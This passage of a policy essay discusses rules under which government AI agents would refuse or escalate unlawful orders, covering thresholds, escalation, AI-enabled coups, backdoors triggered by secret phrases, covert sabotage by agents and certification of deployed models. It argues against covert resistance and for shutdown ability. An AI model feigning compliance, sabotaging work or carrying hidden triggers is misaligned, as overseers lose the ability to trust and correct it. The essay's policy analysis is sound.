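Anthropic's document is less strict about the law but deals more directly with the danger of a government that no longer needs human accomplices. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is to judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude should support such checks even where no statute requires them, which would help against a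 leader who had first changed the law. The test of openness fits intelligence work poorly, because secrecy there is normal and often lawful.

The constitution also has a gap for ordinary abuses. It promises that Claude will not help an operator, the business that deploys it, to act illegally against its users. In a tax office, the user is the official, and the victim is a taxpayer who never interacts with the model. A plan to audit opposition donors probably would not count as a seizure of extreme control, so Claude would have to rely on its general judgement about harm and legitimacy.

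Both companies can rewrite these documents and retrain their models, so a promise that a model will refuse its own maker is guaranteed only until the next version. Anthropic asks Claude not to resist such correction, sensibly, because a model with bad values might resist it too. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general models, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov is a specialised model, and the people most likely to receive an unlawful government order are those using such models. A government that wanted to rely on the published rules would need a commitment that they apply to the version it buys.

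### Procurement rules and bills

Civilian agencies may soon make demands like the Pentagon's. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that would give agencies the right to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. Under the draft, a system could not refuse to produce an answer or analysis because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A refusal based on a criminal statute does not rest on a discretionary policy, so a supplier could argue that the clause permits a law-following agent. The draft would be clearer if it expressly protected such refusals and named someone outside the agency to decide disputes about them.

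The same month, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would turn versions of Anthropic's two bans into law for the Pentagon and keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Congress would then be setting the limits, which would meet Hegseth's objection to unelected executives doing so. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would separately require autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war. Both proposals regulate what officials may do with AI or how a weapon must perform, but leave open whether a general-purpose model on a classified network must refuse when an official breaks those rules.

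## What would a workable rule of refusal look like?

A legislature writing a rule of refusal for government AI agents would have to decide which laws the rule covers, how certain an agent must be that an order is unlawful, what the agent does instead of obeying, who resolves doubtful cases and how compliance is checked. The proposals so far leave most of this open. O'Keefe and colleagues want a "minimally viable" policy that prevents the worst outcomes and gives courts and legislators time to fix its flaws.

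### Which laws count

An agent that enforced every law against its own agency would get little done. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their report on the Cambridge workshop that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Automatic compliance could also give full force to rules that legislators expected officials to apply only rarely.

The list should therefore be short. It could cover killing, torture, unlawful detention, illegal surveillance, interference with elections and, for the armed forces, the main rules of the law of war. If an order seemed to break some other law, the agent would record its doubt and carry on. Some work may need no rule. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give the example of designing information material for national parks.

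Even a short list leaves the question of how literally to read it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that an agent trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a loophole that human soldiers would not take seriously. A leader with a powerful AI adviser could search for arguments that work on such an agent. Reading the rules by their purpose closes loopholes but gives the agent more discretion. One compromise is to read prohibitions by their purpose and exceptions by their exact words, so that anyone who claims an exception to the ban on killing has to meet every condition of it.

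### How certain must the agent be?

Even very accurate agents can raise mostly false alarms when unlawful orders are rare. Suppose a department gives its agents 1,000,000 orders a year, 10 of them unlawful, and the agents recognise 99 per cent of the unlawful orders and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones. They will catch about 10 unlawful orders and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

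If the agents refused every order they flagged, they would block 1,000 lawful orders to stop 10 unlawful ones, and the department would soon look for more obedient agents. Referring flagged orders to a lawyer would be much less disruptive. Reviewing about four alarms each working day, at half an hour each, would take a quarter of one lawyer's working time.

Refusing outright makes sense when lawful orders almost never look like the unlawful ones. Suppose that five of the ten unlawful orders are manifestly unlawful, such as orders to kill prisoners, and that only one lawful order in ten million could be mistaken for one of these. The agents would then refuse about five unlawful orders a year and one lawful order every ten years, so about 98 per cent of refusals would be correct. An agent should therefore refuse manifestly unlawful orders itself and send doubtful ones to a human.

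These results depend on how often officials give unlawful orders. If a government set out to abuse its power and 1,000 of the million orders were unlawful, the same agents would raise about 990 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Congress could monitor the share of alarms that lawyers uphold and treat a sudden rise as a warning.

The harm from each mistake matters too. Let *p* be the probability that an order is unlawful, *H* the harm of carrying out an unlawful order, *R* the harm of refusing a lawful one, and *D* the harm of waiting for a human, who is assumed to decide correctly. Referring the order is better than obeying it when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*, and better than refusing it when (1 − *p*) × *R* is greater than *D*. If *H* is 100, *R* is 50 and *D* is 0.5, the agent should refer every order that has between a 0.5 and 99 per cent chance of being unlawful. If soldiers are under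 fire and *D* rises to 40, referral is never the best choice, and the agent should obey unless *p* is above one third. A tax office and a battlefield therefore need different thresholds, although nobody can measure these harms exactly and a legislature may decide that no military gain justifies some acts.

Referral also depends on the human reviewing each order properly. A lawyer who finds that 99 alarms in 100 are false may start dismissing them all. Küsters and Conradie argue in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* that human oversight of military AI often meets formal requirements while incentives, political pressure and people's tendency to trust machines undermine it. An agency could test its lawyers by mixing invented unlawful orders into the queue, much as airports show baggage screeners fake images of weapons.

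### What the agent does instead of obeying

The possible responses run from a simple question to a report that goes over the commander's head.

| Response | What the agent does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Requests a missing fact or a clearer instruction from whoever gave the order | The wording is ambiguous or the information is old |
| Record | Carries out the order and logs its doubt | The possible breach is minor |
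| Escalate | Pauses and refers the order to a named lawyer or inspector | The order is doubtful and could kill, injure, imprison or spy on someone |
| Decline | States openly that it will not carry out the order, and stops | The order is manifestly unlawful |
| Report | Sends the order and its refusal to an authorised body outside the chain of command | A manifestly unlawful order comes from the top, or an official tries again after a refusal |

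When an agent escalates a doubtful order to a lawyer, the lawyer's answer should be final. If the lawyer confirms in writing that the order is lawful, the agent carries it out, and the lawyer is answerable for the advice. This keeps legal judgement with people, but some unlawful orders will get through. Nobody should be able to approve a manifestly unlawful order this way. The lawyer should not report to the person who gave the order. The rule also needs a default for when nobody answers, which for a search or an arrest should be that the agent waits.

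If the order comes from the president, every executive lawyer ultimately works for the person under suspicion. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests automatically flagging suspicious AI behaviour to a body such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. A statute would have to create this channel, because Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. The channel should carry only refusals and repeated attempts, since a committee that received all 1,000 false alarms would soon ignore them. Copies of the agent should also share a record of refused orders, so that an official can't reword the request and try another copy.

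An agent that refuses an order must do so openly. It should not pretend to comply, do the work badly on purpose, alter files or lock its commander out. Human officials have sometimes resisted by dragging their feet, and Forethought lists this alongside open refusal as a check on power that AI could remove. An agent should not copy them, because a supervisor who finds that it has secretly changed a target list can't tell whether the agent was preventing a war crime or serving a foreign power.

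Davidson sees the same problem with people. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, he was nervous about employees of AI companies secretly sabotaging a training run to keep hidden loyalties out of a model. He thought this was too similar to putting such loyalties in, and wanted both to be taboo. An agent that deceives its commander for good reasons might also deceive its testers. Open refusal also lets a commander give a lawful task to someone else if the agent refuses it by mistake. But a commander set on a crime also learns at once that he needs another way to commit it.

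An AI agent that refuses an order must still let people switch it off. Forethought's 2025 report recommends that autonomous weapons have an off-switch that works separately from the neural network, in case the network itself is the problem.

### Three orders

When President Palmer orders Cyber SEAL Team Six to kill her election opponent, Senator Stephens, the agents should refuse immediately. Asking a lawyer would only cause delay, since no legal advice could make the order lawful. They should report the order straight to Congress, because Palmer commands everyone in the executive branch. If she attached a secret opinion that Stephens is an enemy fighter, it would fail under the strict reading of exceptions, because a candidate travelling between campaign events is not taking part in any fighting. If the order turned out to be part of a training exercise, the refusal would have spoiled the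 exercise and done little other harm.

Dividing the plan into small tasks would hide its purpose from most of the agents, but the one that takes control of the senator's bus can see the passengers and the drop below the bridge. The rule would still work if that one agent refused, so agents that can directly cause physical harm should get the strictest testing.

The AI intelligence analyst from the earlier example, told to search 4,000 people's messages under a memo it isn't allowed to see, should escalate the order to a cleared lawyer. While it waits, it could draft a request for the companies to preserve the messages, so that no evidence is lost. If the lawyer confirms that the search is lawful, the analyst should run it, even if its own reading of the law is different. If nobody answers, it should search only with emergency approval from the attorney general.

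For the third order, suppose an officer tells a drone agent to destroy a building because an informant said three days ago that it held weapons. Attacking a weapons store is lawful, so the agent has no reason to decline, but the duty to verify targets means it should ask for a recent picture or a second source. Harvard's Belfer Center describes warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites, which would give the officer time to look again. The agent should ask for evidence rather than approval, since an officer can approve a strike without looking at anything new. If soldiers were taking fire from the building, the gunfire would itself be strong evidence, and the agent would have much less reason to wait.

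### Objections to machines that refuse

Democracies give elected civilians control of the armed forces, and an army that chooses which orders to obey can threaten democracy. Officers have recently debated this themselves. According to one reply on Lawfare, Graham Parsons, a former philosophy professor at West Point, argued that military leaders may have an ethical duty to resist some extraordinary orders that are not patently illegal. Another Lawfare critic answered that this would make officers "constitutional gatekeepers" and amounts to distrust of the voters. He also asked what such officers should do if the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

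This is a good argument against an agent that refuses orders it considers unwise or unjust. It is much weaker against one that refuses only manifestly unlawful orders, because elected civilians made the laws it applies. The critic himself accepts that an order to launch a coup or to shoot unarmed, peaceful protesters would be illegal. The difficult orders lie between the unwise or unjust and the manifestly unlawful. Maurer (2025), in *Civil Rights, Civilian Supremacy, and a National Security Commitment "Most Severely Tested"*, studies commanders who defy an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home in ways that might violate civil liberties. He finds that neither the usual theory of civilian control nor military criminal law resolves their dilemma. Under the rule described here, an agent would escalate such an order and accept the human's answer. That respects civilian control,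 but it leaves lawyers and courts to protect civil liberties.

Combat may leave no time for any of this. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has to answer for AI target recommendations "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". An agent can check an order against the law of war in that time, but a lawyer probably can't. Armies can do much of the legal work before an operation by approving types of target, areas and levels of expected civilian harm, and by deciding what the agent will do if it loses contact. Defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles raise few legal doubts and would rarely need to refer anything. For the remaining urgent orders, the agent has to obey or refuse on its own judgement, and it will sometimes be wrong. An army that can't accept those mistakes should keep the agent out of that kind of fighting.

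A rival without such limits might also gain an advantage. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS also reports that China's armed forces want to build language models into their command and intelligence systems. But an AI that refuses unlawful orders only refuses to do what the army has already promised not to do, and killing prisoners or bombing hospitals seldom wins wars. The real drawbacks are false refusals and the time that testing takes. Forethought treats slower adoption as a serious problem, arguing that a democracy has to survive foreign competition before anyone can protect it from within. Better models would reduce false refusals, and an agency could shorten the delay by testing new versions while the old ones stay in service.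 A treaty would remove more of the disadvantage, and Küsters and Conradie call for commitments that other countries can verify. Verification is hard with software, because a state could show inspectors one model and deploy another.

The threshold also gives power to whoever sets it. Moving the point of refusal from a 50 per cent chance of illegality to 10 per cent could stop thousands of operations without any vote. AI companies now make much of this choice. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* argues that a company that trains its model to refuse autonomous targeting is judging which uses of force are permissible, a judgment states have traditionally made through treaties. A legislature could instead set the list of laws and the thresholds in a published statute, although some military thresholds would have to stay classified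 so that enemies could not exploit them.

The threshold for refusal can also shift without anyone intending it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a model that learns from its training data that men commit more violent crimes than women, and then refuses an order from a man that it would carry out for a woman. Examiners could test for this by sending identical orders under different names, and for political bias by changing the party of the official or the target.

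### Should military AI sit out a constitutional crisis?

Sometimes the dispute is about who may give orders. If a president refuses to leave office and Congress swears in the opponent, both will claim to command the armed forces, and an agent can't follow the law without choosing between them. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggests that in such crises military AI could either obey its best interpretation of the law or "simply default to sitting them out" and leave them to the human military. Forethought's 2025 report makes a related suggestion, which it describes as speculative, that AI weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an insurrection.

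Under both ideas, anyone attempting a coup would have to persuade people. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. A force of machines trained to stay out of such disputes would not have reached the building at all.

Staying out can also help the plotters. Davidson and his co-authors note that coups have succeeded with very small forces when the rest of the army did not intervene, as in Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 soldiers overthrew the president in 1967. If an army's machines all stood still, whoever still had a few loyal soldiers would have the advantage. Having the machines stay out therefore makes sense only while the human forces are large enough to defend the lawful government. Once a state has automated most of its army,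 designing the machines to stay out is also a choice about who wins. Davidson made a similar point on AXRP, where he said there was "no way to not give an answer", because whoever builds an automated army decides in advance what it will do.

Somebody would also have to decide when a crisis had begun. A president who disliked a court ruling could declare a crisis to stop the machines from protecting the court, and a foreign enemy could attack while the machines were inactive. The ban on firing at citizens is simpler to apply, because it depends on where the weapon is and whom it would hit. But the proposal makes an exception for foreign invaders, and a leader might describe protesters or migrants as invaders.

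The agent could instead take a side according to law. Davidson suggested that it predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its members acted in good faith. Without that condition, the agent would join a coup that the justices supported. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that good faith is hard to define, and worried that machines loyal to the law could make states too stable. The American colonies, for example, broke the law when they left Britain. Davidson accepted that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much, and wondered whether agents in a crisis should instead weigh what is best for the broad future. That would give the agent and its makers enormous power when people would trust them least.

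The safest approach probably combines a narrow rule of refusal with safeguards on military power. Agents would refuse to use force against a country's own citizens, legislature or courts, whoever gave the order, but would continue with defence against foreign attack, medical care and supplies. The state would keep enough human soldiers to guard its institutions and spread command of the machines so that no one person could use them to seize power. Forethought's 2025 report suggests putting small groups of weapons under separate officers, or requiring several people to approve an order to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto it.

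### Enforcing the rule

The test that O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to pass before deployment would have to be very large. If an agent refuses all of 300 unlawful test orders, examiners can be about 95 per cent confident that it would obey fewer than one in a hundred. To be equally confident that it would wrongly refuse fewer than one lawful order in a million, they would need it to obey about three million lawful test orders without a mistake. Computers can run that many, but the result is informative only if the test orders resemble real ones and the agent behaves the same way outside the test. Examiners also can't expect a test to find a backdoor that removes the limits when a user types a secret phrase, one of the dangers O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise.

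Examiners therefore need access to the model's training as well as its answers. They also need to know that the model in service is the one they tested. On AXRP, Davidson and Filan discussed a way to verify this. The developer would deposit a copy of the model with an independent body, and the chips running the model would regularly compare its digital fingerprint with that of the tested version. Any change would require a new test.

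An agent that failed would lose access to sensitive roles, though the agency could still use it for harmless work. Congress could enforce this through purchasing. Forethought points to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, so adding conditions to them is easier than passing a separate law. An executive order already sets a precedent by requiring the government's AI systems to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A president can revoke an executive order but not a statute, and under a statute, an agency that bought an untested agent would be spending money illegally. Somebody outside the agency would still have to discover the purchase, so the same paper proposes preserving logs of government AI use as federal records and giving Congress's auditors more capacity to examine AI in national security.

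Courts could also cancel what an untested agent had done, but that comes too late for a killing. O'Keefe and colleagues describe two technical measures that act earlier. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a verified identity showing it had passed the test, so an untested hacking agent could not get the senator's travel plans from another department's system. Congress could also require the government to run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified ones, much as an iPhone's hardware lets Apple control which apps a user can install. These measures would hinder a covert operation that no judge knew about, but whoever certified the agents could misuse the power, for instance by shutting out a competitor's agents or approving a loyal one. Certification should therefore require more than one body to agree, including at least one outside the president's control.
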